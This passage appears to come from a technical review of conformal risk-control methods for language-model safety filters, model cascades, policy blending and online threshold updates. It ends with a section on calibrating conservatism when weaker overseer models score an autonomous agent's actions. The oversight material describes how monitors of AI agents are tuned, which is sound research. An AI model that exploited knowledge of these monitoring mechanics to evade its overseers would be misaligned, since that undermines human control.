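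With three filters, MultiRisk reduces the first budget by up to two such steps and the second by one. In general, MultiRisk guarantees that the expected loss of every filter is at most its budget, provided the cases are exchangeable and the costs have known bounds. Under further conditions, the unused part of each budget shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

When every intervention has a known minimum loss, Joshi and colleagues first subtract that minimum from V, so they reduce the budget by less. Step 3 can then fail because a reply that triggers no filter has a loss of 0 rather than the minimum. This doesn't affect their experiment, which sets the minimum to 0.

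MultiRisk's guarantee also differs from that of Pareto Testing, which gives a high probability that all the limits hold together. MultiRisk, like CRC, controls each risk only on average over calibration samples. With 500 cases, CRC has a 48% chance of exceeding a 10% budget. If three filters each had that chance independently, about 86% of companies would exceed at least one budget, though mostly by a small amount.

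### The MultiRisk experiment

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on replies by Alpaca-7B, which Dai and colleagues also started from, to prompts from a version of PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 500 cases for calibration and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe content, supplied two scores. One averaged the probabilities of violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and the other averaged those of non-violent crime, defamation and privacy violations. The third score was perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own words a low probability. All three filters replaced the reply with "Sorry, I can't answer that."

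The reward model from Safe RLHF measured the cost of a refusal as its unhelpfulness for the request. Each budget started at 10% of the highest cost in the calibration data, and the researchers then raised one budget at a time to as much as 50%. The test risks stayed close to the budgets over most of this range, and MultiRisk had a lower objective cost than LTT.

The comparison with LTT is weaker than it looks. To make the two kinds of guarantee comparable, the researchers lowered LTT's budgets on the assumption that the loss reaches its maximum whenever LTT's guarantee fails. For example, with δ = 0.05, a budget of 10% of the maximum loss becomes 5.3%. LTT was also subject to the Bonferroni penalty, which testing the candidates in a fixed order, as Pareto Testing does, would have avoided. Joshi and colleagues argue that Pareto Testing would be equivalent to LTT here because every combination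 of thresholds is on the Pareto front, but this only means that the front removes no candidates.

The objective is also a poor measure of helpfulness, because it counts the unhelpfulness of original replies only when the system delivers them. If a reply has an unhelpfulness of 4 and a refusal has an unhelpfulness of 6, refusing makes the user worse off but lowers the objective from 4 to 0. Refusing every request would bring the objective to 0. MultiRisk's objective is therefore probably lower at least partly because it used more of its allowance for refusals than LTT did.

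MultiRisk and MultiRisk-Base performed almost identically. With 500 cases, the imaginary worst case adds only 1/501, or 0.2%, of the maximum loss, which is small compared with a budget of 10%. The two methods differ when there are few cases and interventions occasionally cause a very large loss. Joshi and colleagues simulated samples of 20 calibration cases in which the second filter's intervention usually caused a loss below 1 but had a 1% chance of causing a loss of 90. About 82% of such samples contain no large loss, so MultiRisk-Base often set its threshold too low. Its average loss was 0.67, almost three times the budget of 0.23.

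The corrected version had an average loss of zero. One imaginary loss of 90 spread over 21 cases is about 4.3, far above the budget, so no threshold could pass. With so little data, MultiRisk made its cautious choice, which is to use the highest threshold. At that threshold the filter never acts, so every reply gets through.

### What the budgets limit

That is the opposite of what most people would expect from a safety constraint. The loss formula explains it, since a filter incurs a loss only when it acts. For the violence filter in the experiment, the constraint is

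average of (cost of refusing × 1 if the violence score is above λ₁, otherwise 0) ≤ α₁.

This limits how much is lost to refusals triggered by the violence filter. The constraints for the other two filters have the same form but count only replies that passed the earlier filters. A larger "safety" budget therefore permits more refusals, and a budget of zero switches the filter off. No constraint directly limits how much harmful text reaches users.

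Suppose 30% of a model's replies are harmful, each refusal counts as a loss of 1, and the budgets for all the filters add up to 10%. The system can refuse at most 10% of requests on average, so at least 20% of all requests get a harmful reply even though MultiRisk's guarantee holds. Under the same guarantee, a model whose replies are harmful 2% of the time might deliver almost no harmful replies.

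A limit on refusals is still useful because refusals annoy users, and MultiRisk refuses the replies with the worst scores first, up to the allowance. But a developer who wants to claim that "at most 2% of replies contain violent content" needs a different loss, equal to 1 when a violent reply gets past the violence filter. This loss falls as the filter becomes stricter, so CRC can calibrate the filter directly. The developer can calibrate a privacy filter the same way, on its own loss. If every filter responds by refusing, adding one can only reduce the number of harmful replies that get past the others, so both limits hold without a fixed order or reduced budgets. However, the developer can no longer control the number of refusals.

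Rahman and colleagues use a loss of this kind, which counts a field only if an attacker changed it and the system let it through. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, also limit the risk of what the system delivers. As a language model writes, a guard model checks each completed claim, and the system rewrites claims that look unsafe. The researchers then score the finished replies and calculate an upper bound on their average risk, which holds with a stated probability.

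Their bound has a different weakness, because the same guard model is used both to measure risk and to select which claims to rewrite. A reply's risk is 1 minus the probability that the guard assigns to "safe". Since the system keeps rewriting until this risk is low enough, the harmful text that remains will tend to be text that the guard misclassifies as safe, which would not count as risky in the bound. A developer could check for this by having people label a sample of the delivered replies.

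### Who sets the order and the budgets

In MultiRisk, the provider chooses the order of the filters, the loss assigned to each intervention and the budgets, all before calibration. A refusal is a larger loss to the provider than a warning, for instance, because it is more likely to drive the user away. These losses include the injury a harmful reply might do to people only if the provider adds it.

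The order of the filters can change what users receive. Suppose that of 100 replies, six are above the safety threshold only, four are above the uncertainty threshold only, and five are above both. With the safety filter first, the system refuses 11 and adds a warning to four. With the uncertainty filter first, it adds a warning to nine and refuses six, so five replies with high unsafety scores go out with only a warning. The order also determines which budget those five replies count against, and therefore where calibration sets the thresholds.

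Even when safety is checked first, a later intervention can introduce an unsafe reply. In another of Joshi and colleagues' examples, the second filter prompts the model for a more varied reply, which the framework sends straight to the user. A developer who wants the new reply checked for safety has to add that step and include it in the calibration.

A company can add a new filter at the end of the sequence without changing the existing thresholds, but if it adds one at the front, it has to recalibrate all the others. In practice, this favours the concerns the company thought of first.

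It would make sense for whoever is responsible for the harm, such as a hospital's safety board or a regulator, to set the limit on harmful replies, and for the provider to set the limit on refusals. But it may then be impossible to meet both limits.

### When the budgets cannot all be met

A company can meet any set of limits on refusals by switching its filters off, but those limits can conflict with a limit on harm. If 15% of replies would be harmful and the system may refuse at most 10% of requests, even a perfect filter would let through harmful replies to 5% of requests, so the system could not meet a 2% limit on harm. Real filters also refuse some harmless requests, which makes the conflict worse. *RISA* (2026), a method for calibrating refusals, found that raising the refusal threshold slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests but could also reduce safety on harmful ones.

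If no setting passes, the developer needs to know whether the limits really conflict or the data are too few. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) separates these cases with a confidence interval for every setting and every constraint. The same idea would work like this for a harm limit of 5% and a refusal limit of 10%:

| Setting | Harm, interval | Refusals, interval | Status |
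|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2–4% | 6–9% | Certified |
| B | 3–7% | 5–8% | Undecided |
| C | 1–2% | 14–18% | Ruled out |

If only settings like B and C remained, the company might still be able to certify B with more data. If every setting looked like C, more data would not help, and the company would have to find a better score or a better model, send difficult cases to a person instead of refusing them, or relax a limit and recalibrate on fresh data.

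A procedure can also fail to certify any setting because its statistical test is weak. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, limit the error rate among the cases a system accepts and require it to accept a minimum share of cases. Their algorithm returns "INFEASIBLE" when no setting meets both requirements with enough confidence. On ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, it certified settings with low acceptance rates that a simpler method based on Hoeffding's inequality could not certify. The simpler method did better on another image dataset.

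Sometimes there is too little data to control one risk separately. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, each calibration set contained at most 22 fields for passwords and other credentials, and sometimes none, but a 1% budget needs at least 99. Their method then pools rare fields with other high-risk ones and sets one threshold for the group. The resulting limit is valid for the group's average, but credentials can still fail more often than the limit allows, just as target fields can when the limit applies to an average over all fields.

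## Longer chains of models and blends of two policies

Conformal Arbitrage uses two models and one threshold. A company that rents several models at different prices can chain them in a cascade, which tries the cheapest first and moves to the next until a model's confidence score is high enough to accept its answer. Each model needs its own threshold, and the company has to decide how much error each may contribute. The company can also blend a cautious model with a bolder one, limiting how much more likely any reply can be under the blend than under the cautious model.

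### Judges that pass on hard comparisons

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) describes an early chain of models with a statistical guarantee. The models are judges that predict which of two replies people would prefer, so a developer doesn't have to pay annotators for every comparison. At least a fraction 1 − α of the comparisons the chain decides should match the human choice. If no judge is confident enough, the chain gives no verdict and a person has to decide.

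Jung and colleagues measure a judge's confidence with a method they call Simulated Annotators. They prompt the judge several times, each time showing it a few past choices by one annotator and asking what that annotator would choose now. If five such prompts give the first reply probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the judge picks that reply with a confidence of 0.74, the average.

On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot replies, the probability GPT-4-turbo assigned to its own verdict was off by about 22 percentage points on average. Simulated Annotators reduced this error to 9.5 points, and replacing the annotators' choices in the prompts with random ones raised it only to 11.3. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from prompting the judge repeatedly with varied examples rather than from imitating particular people.

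The thresholds come from fixed-order testing, as in LTT, starting with the strictest. Each test uses an exact binomial bound on how often the judge disagrees with people among the cases it would decide. The same procedure then sets the second judge's threshold, using the cases the first one passed on, and so on down the chain.

With three judges, each test uses δ/3 instead of δ. The chain's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates on the cases they decide, so if every judge is within α, the chain is too. The chance that at least one judge is over the limit is at most δ. (The proof treats the first judge's threshold as fixed when it calibrates the second, although both come from the same data. The effect is probably small.)

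Splitting δ makes each test stricter. With α = 10% and δ = 10%, a threshold can pass only if the judge decides at least 33 calibration cases, even if it agrees with people on all of them. The list therefore has to start at a threshold loose enough for the judge to decide that many cases, or the first test fails and the search ends.

Jung and colleagues used a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, with δ = 10% and 500 calibration cases (392 for Auto-J). They repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data. Coverage is the share of comparisons that the chain decided.

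| Comparisons | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target | Decisions made by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, summaries of Reddit posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, chatbot replies | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J, a benchmark for judges | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

When GPT-4 decided every comparison, it agreed with people about 78% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 63% on Auto-J. Without the safety margin, GPT-4's threshold was set so that agreement on the calibration cases just reached the target. That threshold met the target in only 47.5% of runs on TL;DR and 54.4% on Chatbot Arena, roughly the half one would expect from aiming exactly at the limit.

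The chain also seemed to leave the right comparisons undecided. Three to five people judged each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs, and on average 90% of them sided with the majority on pairs that the chain decided, compared with 82% on pairs that it left undecided. In another test, the researchers calibrated on replies from one group of chatbots and tested on replies from another. The 85% target still held in 91.0% of runs, but coverage fell to 55.4%.

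With five simulated annotators per judge, the Chatbot Arena chain cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per comparison, but with a single prompt per judge it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. The cost figures include only OpenAI's fees, not the cost of running Mistral-7B or of having people decide the remaining 37% to 39% of comparisons.

At a looser target of 80%, the single-prompt chain decided 77.6% of comparisons for about a fifth of GPT-4's price, and a chain without GPT-4 decided 68.3% for about an eighth of GPT-4's price. The weaker judges still met the target because they left more comparisons undecided.

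### Stage risks that add up

Jung and colleagues hold every judge to the same error rate among the cases it decides. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CompCRC, which instead measures each model's errors as a share of all queries.

Suppose the second of three models accepts 10 of 100 queries and answers two of them wrongly. Its error rate among accepted queries is 20%, but it contributes only 2% to the risk of the whole chain. If the first model gives four wrong answers and the third gives three, they contribute 4% and 3%, for a total of 9%. The contributions add up because at most one model accepts each query. The developer can therefore divide a total risk budget α among the stages in any proportion, for instance by giving more to the cheap models so that they answer more queries.

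This measure can be low for a stage that accepts few queries, even if the stage gets most of them wrong. A model that accepts two queries in 100 and gets both wrong also contributes only 2%.

CompCRC keeps the data for choosing the chain separate from the data for testing it. For each benchmark, Sun and colleagues went through these steps:

1. On 255 questions, they tried eight ways of dividing the budget, based on each model's price, its error rate and the share of queries that reach it. For each division, they searched for thresholds that kept every stage within its budget, matched the accuracy of a simple confidence-based router, and cost at most 1.5 times as much. They kept the cheapest setting.
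2. On another 1,000 questions, they compared the remaining candidates and picked the one with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy.
3. They ran the chosen chain on three fresh sets of 318, 318 and 384 questions, one for each stage. Stage k passes if (wrong answers accepted at stage k + 1) / (questions in its set + 1) is at most its budget α_k.
4. If all three stages pass, the developer deploys the chain. If any stage fails, the developer uses a fallback policy chosen in advance.

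A separate set of 300 questions measured the final performance.

The test in step 3 applies the CRC formula to a chain that no longer changes, so the loss doesn't have to fall as a threshold rises. The test works because of a leave-one-out argument over the n test cases and one future case. If the chain passes when any one case's loss is replaced by the worst-case loss, the average loss over all n + 1 cases must be within budget. Each case is equally likely to be the future one, so the expected loss at this stage, counted as zero if the chain fails the test, is at most α_k.

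The guarantee is weaker than a limit on the risk of the chains that pass, because every failed test counts as a loss of zero. In the MMLU experiment, the first stage had a budget of 26.3%. If its true contribution were 28%, it would still pass about one time in five. With failed tests counted as zero, the average loss would be about 6%, well within budget, even though every chain deployed that way would be over the limit.

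Errors by the fallbacks also count as zero. One fallback replaces the whole chain after a failed test. The other handles queries that no model accepts by returning the most confident answer already generated. A chain with very high thresholds could therefore meet almost any budget, because it would reject nearly every query and answer through this second fallback. This made little difference in the experiments, where only three queries needed the second fallback, all among the 300 from GSM8K. All three answers appear to have been wrong, based on the reported accuracy.

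### CompCRC's results at a loose budget

The chain consisted of Llama-3.2-3B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B, in order of price. Sun and colleagues compared their method with Global-CRC, which uses one threshold and one test for the whole chain. The table shows accuracy and cost with a total budget of 45%, with the simple router's cost set to 1.

| Benchmark | CompCRC | Global-CRC | GLM-4-9B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
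| MMLU | 83.3%, cost 1.29 | 82.0%, cost 1.20 | 85.0%, cost 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 75.3%, cost 1.11 | 74.7%, cost 1.12 | 86.7%, cost 1.05 |
| HellaSwag, everyday reasoning | 65.0%, cost 1.11 | 63.0%, cost 1.59 | 69.3%, cost 1.07 |

CompCRC answered four, two and six more questions correctly than Global-CRC out of 300, differences that could easily be chance. Its lower cost on HellaSwag is a more substantial advantage. But the middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than CompCRC on all three benchmarks, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

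A 45% budget lets a system get nearly half of all queries wrong. GLM-4-9B stayed within it on every benchmark on its own, and the smallest model did so on MMLU. The researchers reported this budget because both CompCRC and Global-CRC passed their tests at that level on all three benchmarks, and they note that the guarantee doesn't cover a budget chosen by looking at test results. The smallest budgets at which CompCRC passed were 35% on MMLU, 30% on GSM8K and 40% on HellaSwag. GLM-4-9B's error rates on these benchmarks were 15.0%, 13.3% and 30.7%, respectively, so it would probably have passed tighter limits than the chain did.

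Another problem with the MMLU result is that wrong answers from the three stages came to about 40% in the certification data but 16.7% on the test questions. The gap is about six standard errors, so sampling error can't plausibly explain it. Either the certification questions were much harder than the test questions, so that the two sets were not exchangeable, or one of the figures is wrong. The certification and test figures agree closely on GSM8K (about 21% and 24%) and HellaSwag (about 35% in both).

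Separate budgets show which stage is responsible for a failure, but they can also reject a chain whose total risk is acceptable. On GSM8K with a 25% budget, the adjusted contributions totaled 18.2%, but the chain still failed because the last stage made 11 errors on 384 questions, one more than its budget allowed. Since the guarantee covers only the total risk, a developer could run one test on the whole chain and report each stage's contribution for diagnosis.

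Sun and colleagues also ran Conformal Cascade, a related method that accepts an answer when it is the only one in a calibrated set of plausible answers. It reached 85.0% on MMLU, the same accuracy as a single call to GLM-4-9B. It drew 16 samples from every model it used and cost 18 times as much as CompCRC.

### Capping the likelihood ratio

CompCRC can only accept or reject a finished chain. Conformal Policy Control, which Prinster and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, adjusts a system until its risk is within the budget. The developer starts with two policies, each of which gives the probability of every possible reply to a request. One is a safe policy whose risk is already within the budget, such as the model now in service. The other is an optimised policy that may be more useful but has no safety record.

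The method blends the two by limiting how much more likely a reply may become than it was under the safe policy:

blended probability ∝ min(optimised probability, β × safe probability).

The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. This β caps the ratio of the two probabilities and is unrelated to the drift penalty in RLHF. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy.

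Suppose a risky request has three possible replies. The table shows how often each policy would give them.

| Policy | Refusal | General answer | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Blend, β = 1 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| Blend, β = 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Blend, β = 4 | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| Optimised policy | 10% | 30% | 60% |

At β = 1 and β = 2, the blend gives the general answer more often than either policy does, which a simple average of the two could not do. This happens because the cap lowers the probability of giving the full instructions, and rescaling redistributes the freed probability.

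### Choosing the cap from the safe policy's records

If only the full instructions are harmful, the last column is the risk. In practice the developer doesn't know in advance which replies are harmful, and testing each blend on users could do harm. But the safe policy has already produced replies that people can score, and the developer knows how likely each policy was to produce them.

Suppose the safe policy's records contain 1,000 replies: 600 refusals, 350 general answers and 50 sets of full instructions, which are the harmful replies. At β = 2, the blend gives full instructions four times as often as the safe policy does (20% against 5%), so each of those 50 records gets a weight of 4. Each refusal gets a weight of one third, and each general answer about 1.7. The weights still add up to 1,000, and the harmful replies account for 200 of that, so the estimated risk is 20%.

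As in CRC, the method then adds an imaginary case with the worst possible loss. This case gets the largest weight any reply could have, which is 4 here, so the adjusted estimate is 204/1,004, or 20.3%. A higher cap gives a few records more weight, which makes the estimate noisier. It also gives the imaginary case more weight, which increases the safety margin. A blend with a higher cap therefore needs more data.

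The search starts at the smallest β and raises it until the adjusted estimate exceeds the budget. It stops there even if the estimate for some larger β would be within the budget. With a budget of 15% and steps of 0.1, it would choose β = 1.3, where the estimate is 14.2%, because the estimate at β = 1.4 is 15.1%.

To use the blend, the software draws a reply from the optimised policy and keeps it with probability

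min(1, β × safe probability / optimised probability).

If the software rejects a draft, it draws another. This method, called rejection sampling, produces replies with exactly the blended probabilities. At β = 1.3, the software always keeps refusals and general answers but keeps full instructions only 11% of the time, and it needs about 2.2 drafts per reply. When β is small, drawing from the safe policy and applying a matching rule wastes fewer drafts. To change the risk limit, a developer can recalculate β without changing either policy.

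Because the blend still chooses at random, a user who asks five times at this setting has about a 53% chance of getting the full instructions at least once.

### The stability term

The guarantee for Conformal Policy Control is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss. The stability term ε is the expected relative change in β when one case in the calibration data is swapped for another. With α = 15%, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 16.7%. If one case can move β by 20% on average, the limit is 32%, which is more than twice the budget. More calibration data should usually make β steadier, but the theorem doesn't say how large ε will be in a given problem.

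An advantage of the cap over other ways of mixing the policies is that raising β by 1% changes the probability of any reply by at most about 1%, whatever the two policies are. The proof needs this kind of smoothness. Because it follows from the formula, the developer doesn't have to assume anything about how harm varies with β.

The theorem also assumes that requests keep coming from the same distribution and that the weights are exact. Over several rounds of improvement, the exact weights involve every possible ordering of the past data, which is far too much to compute. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all the earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample. Their experiments test this approximation.

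### Losses that rise and fall

In ordinary CRC, each case's loss can only fall as λ rises. Prinster and colleagues provide a generalised CRC for losses that can rise or fall. It picks the smallest λ for which that value and every larger one meet the CRC condition. This is equivalent to starting at the largest, most cautious λ, working down, and stopping at the first failure.

This helps in the earlier example, where 100 settings each fail on 20% of cases and a last one withholds everything. Ordinary CRC has an expected loss of about 17% there, above the budget of 10%. The generalised rule starts from the last setting and moves on only if the next one passes, which has a 1.9% chance, so its expected loss is about 0.4%.

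The change of direction isn't enough by itself, as a counterexample in the paper shows. With a budget of 0.4 and a maximum loss of 0.6, suppose there are three cases and four settings, from bold to cautious:

| Case | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Two of the three cases are used for calibration, and the third is the test case. With B and C as calibration data, the rule picks setting 1, where A has a loss of 0.6. With A and C it picks setting 2, where B has a loss of 0.6, and with A and B it picks setting 3, where C has a loss of 0.6. The expected loss is therefore 0.6, which is 1.5 times the budget.

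The rule fails here because swapping one case moves the choice to a different setting, and the losses change sharply between settings. By the theorem for generalised CRC, the expected loss is at most α + Kε if swapping a case moves λ by at most ε on average and no loss changes by more than K times the change in λ. A developer who knows K can lower the target in advance to offset the extra Kε.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* separates the original proof into two parts. The first is that CRC is perfectly stable, in the sense the proof needs, if losses only fall as λ rises. The second is that any stable procedure controls risk. If losses can also rise with λ, a developer can keep the second part and look for another source of stability.

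*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that the risk can exceed the budget by at most on the order of √(log m / n), where m is the number of settings and n is the number of calibration cases. Ignoring the constant, that is about 30 percentage points for 101 settings and 50 cases, and 3 points with 5,000 cases. A loss that sometimes rises is therefore a minor problem for a developer with a short list of settings and plenty of data.

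### Filtering medical claims

Prinster and colleagues tested generalised CRC on medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4o had split each answer into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had labelled each claim true or false by comparing it with a reference answer. The system deletes every claim whose confidence score is below a threshold. The loss is the share of remaining claims that are false, or zero if none remain. A stricter threshold can raise this loss, because deleting true claims increases the share that are false.

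The experiments used 20 limits on the average share of false claims, between 0.5% and 10%, each tested on 25 random splits of the data. The average share never exceeded the limit. Generalised CRC also kept at least as many true claims as the two alternatives, and often many more.

One alternative was ordinary CRC with each answer's loss replaced by the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This makes the loss monotone but can greatly exaggerate it. Suppose an answer has ten claims and only the one with the highest confidence is false. When all ten are kept, the true loss is 10%. The strictest threshold that keeps any claim keeps only the false one, so the loss there is 100%, and the adjusted loss is therefore 100% at every looser threshold too. Generalised CRC avoids this by averaging the loss over all answers before taking the highest value, because such extremes mostly cancel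 out in the average.

The other alternative was LTT, which kept fewer claims partly because it offers a high-probability guarantee.

The theorem gives little support to this experiment. The share of false claims jumps each time a claim drops out, so no moderate K limits how fast the loss changes. With 200 thresholds and roughly 3,400 calibration answers, the bound from Aldirawi and colleagues allows an excess of about four percentage points, ignoring constants, which is large compared with a limit of 1%. The good results are therefore mainly empirical. They also depend on labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same model that wrote the answers.

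### Designing sequences with a small model

The claim-filtering experiment involved only one model and a threshold. To test blending policies, Prinster and colleagues used Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, on a synthetic version of protein design. The model had to write sequences of 32 symbols that contained certain patterns. Some pairs of neighbouring symbols were forbidden, and any sequence containing one was infeasible, like a protein that a laboratory can't produce.

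The researchers trained the safe policy on about 100,000 sequences found by a simpler search algorithm, then improved it over 20 rounds with DPO. They chose DPO because earlier work had found that it often produces infeasible sequences. In each round, they capped the new policy before drawing sequences from it.

Without the cap, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80%. With the cap, the share followed the chosen limit, and the sequences still improved. Limits above 60% led to slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A 60% limit makes sense when a failure only wastes one evaluation, but it would be unacceptable for harmful replies.

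In another test, also with artificial constraints, a statistical model chose which records to learn from. The cap kept violations near a 20% limit on three datasets.

Neither experiment blended two large chat models, and longer replies could make that much harder. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the optimised policy makes every token 5% more likely than the safe policy does, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities is about 4.8 for a 32-token sequence and about 17,000 for a 200-token reply. With that ratio capped at 1.3, the software would keep a draft of the longer reply about once in 13,000 tries. The blend might then discard many drafts and mostly return replies that the safe policy already favoured.

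Unlike Conformal Arbitrage, the method also needs the exact probabilities that both models assign to a reply. A program can instantly check whether a sequence contains a forbidden pair, but people or another model would have to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Blending a cautious and a more helpful version of the same chat model, on replies of ordinary length, would show whether the blend is any more useful than the cautious version at a limit of a few per cent.

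## When the guarantees fail or say little

### The least a system must withhold

Calibration determines which answers a system sends, but it doesn't improve the model that writes them. Suppose a model gets 240 of 1,000 requests wrong, and the developer wants at most 10% of the answers sent to be wrong. Even a perfect filter, which withholds only wrong answers, would have to withhold 156. That would leave 84 wrong answers among 844, just under 10%.

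Kotte derives the general minimum. Let μ be the model's base risk, its average loss when it answers every request, and let M be the largest possible loss on one request. Suppose the system answers a share p of requests and keeps the average loss on those answers at or below α.

1. The answered requests contribute at most α × p to μ.
2. The withheld requests contribute at most M × (1 − p), because no loss exceeds M.
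3. Therefore μ ≤ α × p + M × (1 − p), which rearranges to

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α).

With μ = 0.24, α = 0.10 and M = 1, the minimum is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. The table gives the minimum at a 10% target for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models in Kotte's tests.

| Task | 3B model: base risk | 3B model: minimum withheld | 72B model: base risk | 72B model: minimum withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
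| CoNLL-2003, extracting names from news | 42% | 35.6% | 24% | 15.6% |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 55% | 50.0% | 27% | 18.9% |
| NQ Open, questions typed into Google | 84% | 82.2% | 70% | 66.7% |
| MMLU, humanities questions | 35% | 27.8% | 17% | 7.8% |

No statistical method or amount of calibration data can get below this minimum, so a developer should work it out before calibrating. If they estimate μ from 1,000 scored cases, they should subtract about four percentage points from the result to allow for sampling error. The most direct way to lower the minimum is to use a better model, because that lowers μ.

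Real systems have to withhold more than the minimum. If the confidence score is unrelated to the errors, the remaining answers are wrong as often as before, and the system can meet the target only by withholding everything. The same happens if every answer is 24% wrong, because there are no good answers to keep. On the news articles, the 72B model failed at a 10% target and passed at 25%, which is above its base risk. The two confidence scores Kotte used with this model did little better than chance at separating good answers from bad ones on that dataset.

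The formula applies to the error rate among the answers sent. If the budget instead counts errors as a share of all requests, as in the earlier chatbot example, the minimum is (μ − α)/M. That is 14% in the example, since withholding 140 wrong answers leaves 100 errors in 1,000 requests.

### Deferring to a Guardian

A withheld answer adds no loss, but a Guardian's answer can be wrong too. Each deferral removes a loss of at most M and adds whatever loss the Guardian incurs. If the Guardian's average loss on the deferred requests is g, then keeping the risk over all requests within α requires

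share deferred ≥ (μ − α) / (M − g).

With the same figures, a Guardian that gets 5% of the deferred requests wrong must handle at least 14.7% of all requests. If it gets 30% of them wrong, the minimum is 20%. The 30% error rate may be more realistic even for a good Guardian, because deferred requests tend to be hard.

The system also can't meet some targets, however many requests it defers. A router can't bring the error rate below the share of requests that both models get wrong. If the Guardian fails on half of the requests that the Primary gets wrong, both fail on 12%, and no router can meet a 10% limit. To meet that limit, the system must be able to refuse some requests or pass them to a person.

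Conformal Arbitrage never runs into this problem. It measures loss relative to the Guardian, so deferring every request to the Guardian meets any budget. But it still has to make a minimum number of Guardian calls. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 nano was 27.4 points less accurate than GPT-4.1. With a budget of 10 points, at least 17.4% of the questions had to go to GPT-4.1, and the system sent 62.1%. A better routing score could avoid many of these calls.

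### When the requests change

A developer may calibrate a threshold on one kind of request and then have to handle another. Kotte tested this by calibrating thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another, going from news articles to social media posts or Wikipedia, and from trivia questions to Google queries. The average loss on the answers sent exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 runs, and in the other two the model withheld almost every answer. The models' base risk on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%, so meeting the target would have required withholding at least 33% of answers at the low end of that range and 82% at the high end.

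Rahman and colleagues state a standard bound on the risk after a change in distribution. For losses between 0 and 1, that risk is at most α plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If the share of borderline requests rises from 5% to 20% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.15, so the bound allows an extra 15 percentage points of risk. In the earlier example of such a change, the violation rate rose by only 2.7 points. The bound is loose, and developers rarely know the distance needed to compute it.

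A more practical remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold while the system runs. If a higher λ means more caution, the rule is

λ ← λ + γ × (loss − α),

where γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01 and α = 0.10, an error raises λ by 0.009, and a request without an error lowers it by 0.001. The threshold stays level when one request in ten goes wrong. Adding up the steps shows that the total loss beyond the budget equals the net rise in λ divided by γ. As long as λ stays between 0 and 1 without anyone having to cap it, the average loss over T requests can exceed α by at most 1/(γ × T), or one percentage point after 10,000 requests.

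This result doesn't need exchangeability, but someone has to find out whether each answer was wrong. It also counts a withheld answer as zero loss, so a system that answers 20% of requests and gets half of those wrong has an average loss of 10%, which meets the budget.

Online updates work best when conditions change slowly. In one of Kotte's tests, which split datasets in their original order to imitate drift over time, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 runs, while updated thresholds missed it in only one. The threshold adjusts gradually. At a step size of γ = 0.01, moving it from 0.5 to 0.9 takes at least 45 errors. In the transfers between datasets, the change was abrupt and the base risk was at least four times the target. Updated thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 runs at each of seven step sizes.

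But these transfers may not have been a fair test of online updates. After an error, the published rule lowers the confidence needed to answer, so the system answers more often instead of less. Nine of the 16 runs withheld at most 17% of answers, when each needed to withhold at least 39%. This shortfall would be expected if the experiment used the rule as printed, but the good results on gradual change would then be hard to explain.

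Even a correct rule would control errors only as a share of all requests. Kotte proves that, under arbitrary change, no procedure can guarantee the error rate among the answers it sends if it gets feedback only on those answers. A monitor that also got feedback on withheld answers met the target in all 16 runs, and on easier data it still sent 65% to 97% of answers. This monitor requires someone to check answers that users never see.

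### A limit on the long-run average

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use online updates for agents that take many steps on their own. At each step, the agent has several possible actions, including a safe baseline such as doing nothing. Weaker models act as overseers and score every action. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's, and the system picks the action with the highest value of

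usefulness − λ × penalty.

The update raises λ after a harmful action and lowers it slightly after a harmless one. At some level, λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, and the agent always takes the baseline action, which the theorem assumes does no harm. Since λ can't rise more than one step beyond λ̄, the average loss over the first T steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T,

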